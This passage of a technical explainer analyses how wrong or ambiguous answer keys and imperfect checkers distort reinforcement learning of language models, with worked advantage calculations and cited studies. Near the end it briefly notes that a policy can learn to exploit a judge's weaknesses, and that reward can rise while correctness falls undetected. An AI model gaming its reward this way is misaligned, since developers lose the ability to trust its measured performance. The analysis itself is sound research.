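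X-Coder's figure is high largely because some tasks lacked input and output formats, which accounted for 94% of the wrong test results. The team added a filter to reject such tasks before building the final training set, so the audit overstates the errors in the data the model was trained on. The audit also shows that errors aren't necessarily random, since one gap in the generator's instructions can produce the same fault hundreds of times.

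Error rates also depend on whether whole tasks or their parts are counted. In a separate test, X-Coder applied its solution-selection method to 500 existing programming tasks with trusted tests. The chosen solutions failed 7.85% of the individual tests, but 15% of the tasks had a chosen solution that failed at least one. Similarly, in Agent-R², only two rubric points were invalid, both because of wrong calculations, but 14 of the 100 tasks departed from their planned workflow. Some of these tasks replaced a causal analysis with simple descriptive calculations, and others left out a requested document.

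The measured fault rate can also depend on what counts as a fault. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes an audit in which two annotators reviewed each of 150 generated questions. At least one annotator found more than a minor fluency problem in 8% of the questions, but no question drew a serious objection from both. Counts of human edits are even harder to interpret. For *DisastQA* (2026), a disaster-management benchmark, people rewrote 80% to 100% of the open-ended answers that models had drafted. This isn't an error rate, because they edited the answers to make them more concise as well as to correct errors and ambiguities.

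Nearly all of these audits come from the teams that built the data. Teams with poor results have less reason to publish them, so the true range for generated training sets may well be worse than the one in the table.

### Error rates in exams and benchmarks

People also write wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang examined 600 random training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset that pairs ordinary questions with database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. One researcher proposed each correction, another checked it, and a third settled the two disagreements. Error rates reported elsewhere are often much lower. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong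 keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam, and none among 48 questions from two other exams. Its team may have missed some errors because it reviewed only questions that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly.

Penfield Labs found faulty answer keys for 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions (6.4%). In 24 of the questions, a statement was attributed to the wrong speaker. Three expert annotators for *LazyMem* (2026), another memory system, independently identified 19 LoCoMo keys with the wrong person, a wrong date or an unsupported claim about time. MemBuilder's 8% rate of wrong answers is therefore not unusual, even by the standards of benchmarks.

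LoCoMo's errors didn't affect MemBuilder's training, but they do affect its test scores. When two systems answer the same questions, both often lose a point to the same wrong answer key, so Penfield Labs goes too far in arguing that a 6.4% error rate makes small differences between systems impossible to interpret. Still, MemBuilder's gain from reinforcement learning on LoCoMo was about 2.5 points, or roughly 50 questions, which is fewer than the number of wrong keys. If the version trained with reinforcement learning matched those keys more or less often than the version without it, the measured gain could be noticeably too large or too small.

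### Why an error rate doesn't carry over

The average error rate can hide large differences between types of question, even within one dataset. If MemBuilder's sample had the mix its instructions call for, about 20 of the 100 questions required reasoning about time. If all six time errors fell among those 20, about 30% of the time questions had wrong keys, compared with 2.5% of the other 80. Shen and colleagues don't give this breakdown, so the real difference may be smaller. A developer training a calendar assistant should still expect a higher share of wrong keys than the overall 8%.

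The subject determines which mistakes are possible and how precisely a question can specify its answer. Generated programming tasks can fail because they omit the input format, a problem that doesn't arise in questions about a conversation. A request for "the best customers" in a database could mean those who spent the most or those who ordered most often, and a query has to use one of these readings. Arithmetic problems are rarely ambiguous in this way. A generator may also be much better at one subject than at another.

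Questions that seem difficult are also much more likely to be faulty. Deng and colleagues had a strong search model attempt each draft question, then had annotators check 50 drafts that it had solved too easily and 50 that it had failed to solve. Among the easy drafts, 96% had a unique answer and 98% had unambiguous wording. Among the unsolved drafts, the figures were 72% and 74%. The unsolved group contained only drafts that the team later managed to repair, so unsolved drafts as a whole may have been worse. After repair, 90% had a unique answer and 88% were unambiguous.

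Checkers can also become less reliable on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that works without a stored answer. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. An unusual number of failed rollouts on hard questions may therefore result from faulty questions and checker errors, as well as from the policy's mistakes.

Selecting questions by difficulty, which developers do to avoid those that the policy always or never solves, can increase the share of invalid questions. R-Zero, for example, keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree, but answers can also disagree this much because a question is ambiguous or incomplete. In round five, 39.5% of all the questions were valid, compared with only 27.64% of those that passed the filter. An audit before such filtering can therefore overstate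 the quality of the training data.

Checking only cases where a model disagrees with the key changes the rate in a similar way. Zhu and Kang studied mathematics problems on which a model's answer had been marked wrong. The key left out at least one valid answer in 9.0% of them. In total, 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were right, including those equivalent to the key's answer but not recognised as such. An initial estimate, from only 20 cases, was 40%. These rates don't apply to the whole set of problems, because incomplete keys are more likely to appear among the disagreements.

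The rate at which a strong model disagrees with the answer keys is, by itself, a poor estimate of how many keys are wrong. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, found wrong and inconsistent keys in its training data and had another model solve the questions. That model matched about 80% of the keys on its first attempt and another 8% after further attempts. Some of the remaining keys may have been wrong, but some of the questions may have been too hard for the model.

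## What does a wrong or ambiguous key do to a training update?

If about 8% of the stored answers are wrong, as in MemBuilder's sample, roughly one comparison in twelve uses a wrong answer. The effect on the policy depends on which answers its rollouts give. Suppose the generator stored "2 hours" for the train journey from 9:40 to 12:40 and, as before, five of the eight rollouts end on 3 hours, two on 2 hours and one on 4.

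Two rollouts now earn 1 and six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The table compares the resulting advantages with those under the correct key.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage if the key is "3 hours" | Advantage if the key is "2 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (right) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 2 hours (wrong) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 4 hours (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

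With the wrong key, the update makes 2 hours more probable and 3 hours less probable. The five correct rollouts get the same advantage as the one that ends on 4 hours, because none of the six match the key. Each rollout that ends on 2 hours gets a larger advantage than a correct rollout would get from a correct key, because fewer rollouts match the wrong key. If a share q of the rollouts matches the key, each match gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), so when only one rollout in eight matches a wrong key, that rollout gets +2.65.

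If the policy trained on this question often enough and nothing else counteracted the updates, "2 hours" would become its dominant answer. Once all eight rollouts gave that answer, every advantage would be zero, and the training log would show the question as solved.

### When the key holds only one of the right answers

An ambiguous question does a different kind of damage, because the update can penalize a valid answer as heavily as a wrong one. Suppose the train crosses into another time zone, so that 3 hours and 4 hours are both defensible, but the key lists only "3 hours". Three rollouts match it, three end on 4 hours and two give answers that are wrong on any reading. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.484, so the three matches get +1.29, while the three 4-hour answers and the two errors all get −0.77.

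If the key listed both answers, the six right rollouts would get +0.58 each and the two wrong ones −1.73 each. The incomplete key therefore also cuts the penalty on the two wrong rollouts by more than half.

When a question is ambiguous and its key follows one valid reading, the policy still learns a right answer, so the harm depends on whether the keys resolve such ambiguities consistently. If "last month" always means the previous calendar month in the keys, the policy learns that convention. If the reading varies unpredictably from question to question, the advantages become partly random.

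Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured how large the random part can get. They used Reddit posts asking for film recommendations, which get replies from 5.3 people on average. The existing training method scores eight generated lists against one person's reply. The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons, all eight lists got the same score, so the policy learned nothing from them. Scoring against all the replies together cut the share of tied comparisons to 12.4%.

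Training with the pooled reward matched the old method's 2,000-step result in 25% to 53% of the steps across ten combinations of model and dataset. When the team trained three sizes of model until neither method improved, only one ended clearly better with the pooled reward. Incomplete keys therefore seem to have mostly slowed training in this case. Recommendations are much more open-ended than most factual questions, so the effect is probably smaller for typical generated pairs.

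Some factual questions also have valid answers that their keys omit. For *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) had five search models attempt 49,938 training questions from three existing datasets, 16 times each. Four commercial models then judged whether the evidence supported the answers that differed from the key, and the team kept answers with at least three votes. People agreed with 96 of 100 sampled decisions. The process found additional answers for 19% of all the questions and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, which require several linked facts.

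The two answers often differ only in how specific they are. One question asks where a woman's husband died. The key is Constantinople, and the alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which is in that city. A policy that finds the more precise answer gets the same answer score as one that names the wrong city.

Zhang and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the same questions, one with the original single keys and one with the expanded keys. On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, the model trained with expanded keys scored 48.4, compared with 44.4 for the other. Better keys may explain only part of this gap. The model trained with expanded keys also learned to list more than one answer when a question seemed ambiguous, about 1.5 on average. This gave it more chances to match, although the score penalises surplus answers.

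### Active and inactive wrong keys

Yang and colleagues call a wrong key active if the policy can produce that wrong answer, and inactive if it can't. An inactive key matches no rollout, so it wastes the question but doesn't move the policy towards the error. An active key reinforces the error whenever some rollouts match it, as in the train example.

Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every wrong key active, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, a wrong key's effect depends on how often its answer appears among the rollouts. If each rollout has a 1% chance of producing that answer, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing at least one match. At 5% per rollout, the group's chance is 34%, and at 25% it is 90%. A key can also become active during training, as updates from other questions change what the policy writes.

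Wasted questions also hurt training, but Yang and colleagues found that active wrong keys lowered accuracy in mathematics more than inactive ones did at every error rate they tested.

Policies also differ in how readily they adopt an active wrong key. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the correct keys with the policy's own most frequent wrong answer. When they trained a Llama model on mathematics, its training reward rose along nearly the same curve with 90% of the keys wrong as with none wrong, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. Most other models in the study earned less reward as the share of wrong keys grew, which means they were slower to learn the errors. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training, which included much more mathematics for the Qwen models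 than for Llama.

### The same transcripts as targets and as rewards

A study of speech recognition gives the most direct evidence on how many errors pass from a key to a policy. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, wanted to adapt a small speech recogniser, the student, to phone calls with a bank. They transcribed 54 hours of recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The transcripts had word error rates of 14.6% to 26.4%, depending on the version of Whisper.

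The team used the same Whisper transcripts for both SFT and GRPO. SFT trained the student to reproduce them. In GRPO, the student generated four transcripts of each recording, and each received a reward of 1 minus its word error rate against Whisper's transcript.

The SFT student copied nearly 100% of Whisper's errors. The GRPO student copied 68% of them in recordings where Whisper made a single error, and 27% in recordings with 11 or more. With the weakest version of Whisper, the SFT student had a word error rate of 32.1% on new calls and the GRPO student 14.1%. With transcripts written by people instead, the rates were 10.3% and 10.8%. GRPO was no better than SFT when the transcripts were correct, so its advantage came from its tolerance of errors.

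Subtracting the group's mean reward provides this protection. Suppose a caller says "transfer fifty pounds to savings" and Whisper transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen". All four rollouts have "fifty", but two get "savings" wrong. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 against Whisper's transcript, and would be 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8 against a correct one. Whisper's error lowers every rollout's reward by the same amount, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases, and the student still learns to get "savings" right.

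The cancellation fails as soon as one rollout contains "fifteen", because that rollout then gets a higher reward than the others. GRPO therefore filters out a teacher's errors only if the student seldom makes the same ones. The student doesn't have to be accurate. Before this training, its word error rate on the bank calls was 66%, yet Whisper's particular errors appeared in only 10% to 30% of its rollouts.

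SFT removes this protection. After SFT on Whisper's transcripts, the errors appeared in more than 95% of the rollouts. The rollouts also became so alike that their rewards hardly differed, which gave GRPO only a weak training signal. A student trained with SFT and then GRPO ended at 22.8%, much worse than the one trained with GRPO alone. Starting with SFT was necessary only for languages such as Hindi, where the English-trained student couldn't write the script.

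GRPO's protection was also only partial. The student copied 68% of isolated errors, although at first it had produced them in 30% of its rollouts or fewer. Reinforcement of active errors would cause such a rise, but a student that gets better at recognizing speech may also start to make the same mistakes as Whisper on difficult words. Kumar and colleagues explain the lower rate in badly corrupted recordings by the number of separate mistakes a rollout would have to share with the transcript. Another reason may be that many of the extra errors are words that Whisper invented, which the student has no reason to produce.

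A transcript with one wrong word still has many correct words, so a policy that never makes the same error can learn almost as much from the recording. Most answer keys don't have this advantage. If a short key such as "2 hours" is wrong, it has no other part to match, and a policy that never gives that wrong answer learns nothing from the question.

### When the generator and the policy make the same mistakes

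Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. If the models had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often.

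Choosing a generator from another developer only partly reduces shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. It used file compression to measure how similar each pair's writing was in structure, then checked how often the pair gave the same wrong answers. Even the most different fifth of pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, averaging 0.086 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The most similar fifth averaged 0.167.

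*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to hard science questions with high confidence. The evidence is thin because the test had only 46 questions and some of the shared errors may come from faulty keys in the benchmark.

Wrong keys are probably active more often when the generator and the policy share training data or ancestry. This is an inference, though a fairly direct one, because none of these studies trained a policy on another model's keys. A related generator tends to make mistakes that the policy already makes occasionally, and those are the mistakes that training reinforces. An unrelated generator may write just as many wrong keys, but fewer of them would be active.

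On this reasoning, CapRL, whose generator is a larger relative of its policy, is more exposed to shared errors than MemBuilder, which pairs a Qwen policy with Claude. However, MemBuilder's policy was first trained to copy another Claude model's memory updates. Those updates came from different dialogues, so the policy couldn't have learned the keys' particular errors from them, but it may have learned general habits, such as a way of miscounting days. The finding on accuracy also suggests that as a policy approaches its generator's accuracy, more of its remaining errors may match the generator's.

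A mistake may spread even if it starts out rare in the policy. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a teacher grades every token by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. The team deliberately made the teachers end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs. Students that almost never made this error didn't pick it up in 42 training steps. But in one pairing of Qwen models, students that already made it in 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps.

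Longer training also weakened the protection. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen students that had started without the error adopted it. These thresholds don't apply to answer keys, because a teacher that grades every token gives far more detailed feedback than a stored answer. But the results do show that a low starting rate can delay an error without preventing it.

### Youden's index and the share of bad answers

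Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of what happens over many updates. For a given question, let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer. The checker rewards a good answer with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a bad one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). The difference between the two is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

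A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that favours bad answers has a negative J. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, GRPO changes the share of bad answers at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate, a setting for the size of the updates, and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The fraction J / σ(p) is the gap between the average advantage of a good answer and that of a bad one. The last factor is largest when half the answers are bad and shrinks towards zero when nearly all are good or nearly all are bad, because the rollouts then offer little contrast.

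Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of bad answers falls towards zero.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic change.
- If J is below 0, the share of bad answers grows until it reaches 100%.

The model in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that checker errors slow training down but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, for example, training would take roughly twice as many steps.

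Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python tasks, with eight rollouts per task, and randomly reversed some of the test results. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after two epochs.

| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
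|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was −0.1, which is good evidence that the sign of J matters. The collapse was surprisingly severe for a value so close to 0. Rad and colleagues suspect that the policy began writing programs that were too long and got cut off. These programs earned no reward, which may have pushed J down further.

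The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that the type of error also matters, and the equation gives a reason. A policy that fails 87% of the time earns few rewards from a checker that never accepts a bad program, so σ is small and the update is large. The predicted initial rate of improvement is about 2.3 times as high as with the checker that accepts 70% of bad programs. In practice the difference would be smaller, because many groups of eight would contain no reward.

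The noisy runs were still behind in accuracy when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which false negatives from ordinary rule-based checkers slowed early learning and lowered the final result. Those false negatives weren't random, which may explain the difference.

### Why a stored error behaves differently

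The model and the experiment both assume that errors are independent across rollouts. If the checker wrongly rejects one correct program, it will probably accept the next, so over many rollouts correct programs earn more reward than incorrect ones. If 8% of verdicts were reversed at random, about three of the 40 gradings for each MemBuilder question would be wrong, and the rest would outweigh them. But a wrong key repeats its error every time, because all 40 gradings use the same wrong answer.

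Youden's index (J) can be calculated for a single question. In the train example with the key "2 hours", none of the five right rollouts earns a reward, so TPR is 0. Two of the three wrong rollouts do, so FPR is 0.67 and J is −0.67. If no rollout had matched the key, both rates would be 0 and so would J. A wrong key can't give a positive J on its own question, because it never rewards a right answer. More training makes up for random checker errors, but it strengthens the effect of an error stored in the key.

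For the ambiguous question, the key rewards three of the six right rollouts and neither of the wrong ones, so J is 0.5. J approaches 1 as the policy shifts towards the key's reading of the question. In the model, an ambiguous key still reduces errors on its question, though it also makes the other valid answer less likely, while an active wrong key increases errors.

Averaging J over the whole training set hides this. Suppose 92% of the questions have perfect keys, with a J of 1, and 8% have wrong keys like the one in the train example. The average J is then about 0.87, which looks safe, but training still makes the policy worse on the 8% of questions with wrong keys while improving it on the rest.

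Zhu and Kang raise the same objection to earlier work that found reinforcement learning robust to noise. One such study reversed up to 40% of the rewards at random, whereas checkers in practice usually follow fixed rules and return the same result each time they check the same answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) similarly finds that the overall error rate can explain the effect of random checker errors, but that systematic errors can delay learning, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their pattern.

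A developer can't tell from the reward which of these is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. It also proves that what a developer observes during training is, in general, not enough to detect the errors the checker accepts.

### How other questions can correct the policy

If a question has a wrong key, only other questions can push the policy towards the right answer, which they can do because all questions update the same parameters. A policy that learns from hundreds of correct keys how to subtract clock times becomes more likely to answer 3 hours on the train question too, even though that question's own key pushes it away from that answer.

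Yang and colleagues observed this effect and named it "early correctness coherence". They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong keys, and took the most common answer among the rollouts as the policy's answer to each problem. They then compared these answers with the true ones, which they had withheld from training for the mislabelled half. Early in training, the policy got better at the mislabelled problems about as fast as at the correctly labelled ones. With active wrong keys, its accuracy rose above 60% on both halves. Later, the mislabelled half fell behind. (The team uses the early phase to replace suspect keys with the policy's own majority answers.)

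They also derived conditions for the effect. The right answer to a mislabelled question must start out more probable than the stored wrong one, and updates from correctly labelled questions must on average help with mislabelled ones. The right answer then keeps gaining on the wrong one as long as the share of wrong keys is below

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions. The number γ measures how much an update from a correctly labelled question helps with a mislabelled one.

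If the advantages are equally large on both, the threshold is γ / (1 + γ). With a γ of 1, training could tolerate wrong keys on up to half the questions. With a γ of 0.25, the limit would be 20%, and an error rate of 8% would require a γ of at least about 0.09. A developer can't easily know γ in advance, so the formula is more useful for understanding the effect than for setting a safe error rate. It suggests that a set of closely related questions can tolerate more wrong keys than a collection of unrelated ones.

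The formula also suggests why the mislabelled questions fall behind later. Once the policy solves most of the correctly labelled questions in every rollout, their advantages drop to zero and G_c shrinks. The mislabelled questions still produce a mixture of matches and mismatches, so they continue to influence the update. As G_c falls, training can tolerate a smaller share of wrong keys.

The first condition fails if the policy shares the generator's mistake, because the policy is then more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one from the start. Training on other questions would have to overcome both this tendency and the effect of the wrong key.

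The second condition may fail when many wrong keys follow the same pattern. Yang and colleagues made their active wrong keys by substituting incorrect answers the policy had just produced, so the errors had no common source and, unlike stored keys, didn't stay fixed. But a model that writes real keys can repeat one mistake across many questions. If several of the date and time errors in MemBuilder's keys came from the same miscounting rule, training on each would reinforce the others through the shared parameters that normally help correct errors.

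Li and colleagues produced a case of this kind in *ErrOPD*. One of their student models often ran past the end of a list but never ended it early. Training with a teacher that sometimes ended lists early stopped the student from running over, but also taught it to end lists early. A teacher without that fault stopped the overruns just as completely and did not introduce a new error.

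## Does averaging over several questions dilute the errors?

MemBuilder grades each rollout on five questions. Averaging the scores reduces random errors, but a wrong answer key still affects the update unless every rollout gets the same score on that question. If the rollouts' scores differ only on that question, the wrong key can determine the whole update, even when the other four keys are correct.

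### What averaging removes

Suppose the judge has an independent 8% chance of reversing each verdict. One memory supports the right answer to every question, and another supports four-fifths of them. The expected gap between their scores is 0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.08), or 0.168, for any number of questions. The random part of the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / m) for m questions, which is 0.172 with five questions and 0.086 with twenty. The noise is therefore about as large as the expected gap with five questions and about half as large with twenty.

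Wrong keys behave differently because every rollout faces the same ones. If a share e of the keys is wrong and nothing else goes wrong, the task reward is

r_task = (1 − e)S + eW

where S is the share of correctly keyed questions that the rollout gets right and W is the share of wrong keys that it matches. Asking more questions measures S and W more precisely but doesn't lower e. With an error rate of 8%, an average over a thousand questions still gives 8% of its weight to matching errors.

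If no rollout matches the wrong keys, W is 0 for all of them. If one key in five is wrong, each rollout that answers that question correctly then scores 0.2 less than it should. If every rollout answers it correctly, the group's mean also falls by 0.2, so the advantages stay the same. The same cancellation protected the speech recogniser from most of Whisper's errors. The question with the wrong key contributes nothing to training, but the other four still train the policy normally.

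The cancellation isn't always exact in practice. For example, MemBuilder multiplies the task reward by a length factor. If two memories both deserve full marks and have length factors of 1 and 0.8, their rewards should differ by 0.2. If a wrong answer key lowers both task rewards from 1 to 0.8, the difference shrinks to 0.16, which slightly weakens the length penalty.

Selecting questions at random can do more harm. Yang and colleagues' formula for CapRL++ averages over N questions drawn at random from those available for an image. If each caption gets its own draw, a wrong key lowers the scores of only those captions whose draw includes it. Using the same draw for the whole group would avoid this.

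### One wrong key in five

A user says on Monday 11 March that her sister got married "the day before yesterday", which was Saturday 9 March. The generator writes a question about the wedding date but miscounts and stores 10 March as the answer. It also writes four other questions with correct answers, and the memories from all eight rollouts support those answers. Seven of the memories date the wedding to 9 March, and the eighth dates it to 10 March.

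The seven correct rollouts score 4/5, and the one with the false date scores 5/5. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The rollout with the false date gets an advantage of +2.65, and the others get −0.38 each.

The advantages would be the same if the wedding question had been the only one. Averaging cut the false rollout's lead from 1 to 0.2, but it cut the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the effect. In a group of k rollouts, if one scores higher than the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is always √(k − 1), however small its lead. The four correct keys make no difference because every rollout did equally well on them.

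The update makes everything in the eighth rollout's output more probable, including the false date, and makes the seven correct outputs less probable. MemBuilder gives the most-used collection four times the weight, which could make this worse, since that collection may well be the one holding dated events. If the policy made the same miscount as the generator, so that seven rollouts stored 10 March and one stored 9 March, the only correct rollout would get an advantage of −2.65.

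In practice, rewards would not tie exactly, because length penalties differ between rollouts. But if penalties cut the false rollout's reward by 10% and the other seven rewards by evenly spaced amounts from 0% to 15%, the false rollout's advantage would still be +2.16.

Real differences between the memories dilute the error more. Suppose the eight memories support 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 of the correctly keyed questions, and one of the memories that support two also contains the false date. Matching the wrong key raises its advantage from −0.58 to +0.44. The policy still learns the error, but the best memory has a much larger advantage, +1.60. Wrong keys therefore have the most influence in sessions that the policy otherwise handles reliably, and such sessions should become more common during training.

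The problem depends on the division by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this step. The false date would then get +0.175, compared with +0.875 if the wedding question stood alone, so averaging over five questions would cut its effect to a fifth. Other methods magnify rare successes even more than GRPO does. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, by Budianu and Bejar, examines a method that weights each success by (N − K)/K when K of N attempts succeed. If the only rewarded attempt among eight is wrong, it gets a weight of 7, compared with √7, or about 2.65, under GRPO.

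Drawing more rollouts wouldn't solve the problem either. If the policy writes the false date 1% of the time, going from eight rollouts to 64 raises the chance that a group contains it from 8% to 47%. A lone match among 64 would get an advantage of +7.94. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen models on school mathematics with random checker errors. The resulting loss of accuracy persisted as the number of rollouts per question grew, although the model in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that such errors only slow learning.

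### How many updates involve a wrong key?

If 8% of keys are wrong and the errors are independent, 34% of five-key sets contain at least one wrong key (1 − 0.92⁵). Of MemBuilder's 2,400 sessions, about 690 would have one wrong key and 130 would have two or more. With one question per session, only 8% of sessions would have a wrong key, so asking several questions spreads the errors over many more updates.

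About 960 of the 12,000 keys would be wrong. At 40 gradings per key, they would account for about 38,400 of the 480,000 gradings. If the error rate were anywhere in the audit's plausible range of 4% to 15%, 18% to 56% of sets would contain at least one wrong key, and 19,200 to 72,000 gradings would use one. Many of these gradings do no direct harm, because a wrong key creates no false difference between rollouts when all of them match it or none do.

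The errors within a session may not be independent, because Shen and colleagues had Claude write all five pairs in one call, from the same conversation and the same retrieved memories. If Claude misdated the wedding, it might also write a wrong answer to a question about how many days later the user started a new job. A rollout with the false date would then score 0.4 higher than one with the correct date, and two questions with correct keys would be needed to offset that. If wrong keys always came two to a session, they would affect only 20% of sessions, but they would distort the reward more in each one.

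The instructions to Claude may have the opposite effect, because they spread out the error-prone time questions, with about one in each session. If 30% of the time questions and 2.5% of the others had wrong answer keys, rates consistent with the audit, about 37% of sets would contain at least one wrong key.

The audit can't show whether errors cluster within sessions. A random sample of 100 questions from 12,000 would contain, on average, fewer than two pairs of questions from the same session. Checking all five questions in each of 20 sessions would take about the same effort and give some evidence of clustering or its absence.

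Clustering also limits how much averaging reduces errors. If the errors in a set of m questions have a correlation of ρ, the set is equivalent to only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. With an assumed correlation of 0.25, five questions would be equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied this formula to checker errors in 24,998 groups of eight mathematics solutions written by a small Qwen model. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, so a group of eight averaged out errors about as well as 1.7 independent solutions would. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units written as text. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions, which Xin didn't separate from the form of the answers.

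Correlation across rollouts can make errors less harmful, because an error that affects all eight rewards equally cancels out, while an error in a single reward creates a false difference. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that scattered errors reach more groups. At a 10% rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one reversed reward.

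### From the memory to the reward

Even with a correct answer key, a fact in the memory earns a reward only if retrieval finds it, the answering model uses it correctly, and the judge accepts the answer.

In MemBuilder, the answering model receives the core block and the ten stored entries most similar to the question, so it can miss a relevant entry that ranks eleventh. Accuracy also depends on which model answers. When Shen and colleagues had several models answer LoCoMo's questions from the same memories, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 84.23% correctly, GPT-4.1 81.51% and an untrained Qwen3-4B 74.61%. On another set of memories, GPT-4.1-mini, which answers during training, scored 80.88% and Claude 82.61%. These comparisons don't measure how often even the best model fails to use a fact that is in the memory.

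Missing facts may be less common than wrong keys. In another human check of 100 questions from the training set, the policy had failed to store the necessary information for three, while the audit found eight wrong keys. Both samples are small, and the number of missing facts depends on which version of the policy wrote the memories. But if most memories contain the facts, close scores like those in the wedding example are probably common, and a wrong key can have a large effect.

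In the last step, the judge is told to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the key, though dates must match the key's date or period. A lenient judge can hide a small error in the key by accepting 9 March when the key is 10 March, but it will also accept wrong answers when the key is right.

Fixed rules tend to make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accepted a wrong answer (their precision was at least 0.99). However, their average recall, the share of matching answers they accepted, ranged from 0.86 for the simplest checker to 0.93 for the best. One rejected answer was 45°, when the key was π/4. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. Answers about a conversation vary at least as much, so a judge is a reasonable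 choice for MemBuilder, even though judges also make errors.

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for several kinds of checker. The table adds Youden's index J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates.

| Checker | Material | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
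| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Right answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge | Medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge | Science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The judge tested on it halves the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers. A judge that compares short facts such as names and dates probably does better, since it doesn't have to work out whether two formulas are equivalent. (Judges also have weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit, which is a separate problem.)

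A worked example shows how the steps combine. The following rates are assumptions, not measurements:

- Retrieval finds the relevant entry 95% of the time.
- The answering model answers correctly from that entry 95% of the time and guesses correctly without it 5% of the time.
- The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

If the fact is in the memory, the chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. The chance of a reward is then 0.905 × 0.95 + 0.095 × 0.10, or about 0.87. If the fact is missing, the chance of a reward is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.14. The difference is 0.73, so the errors remove about a quarter of the signal.

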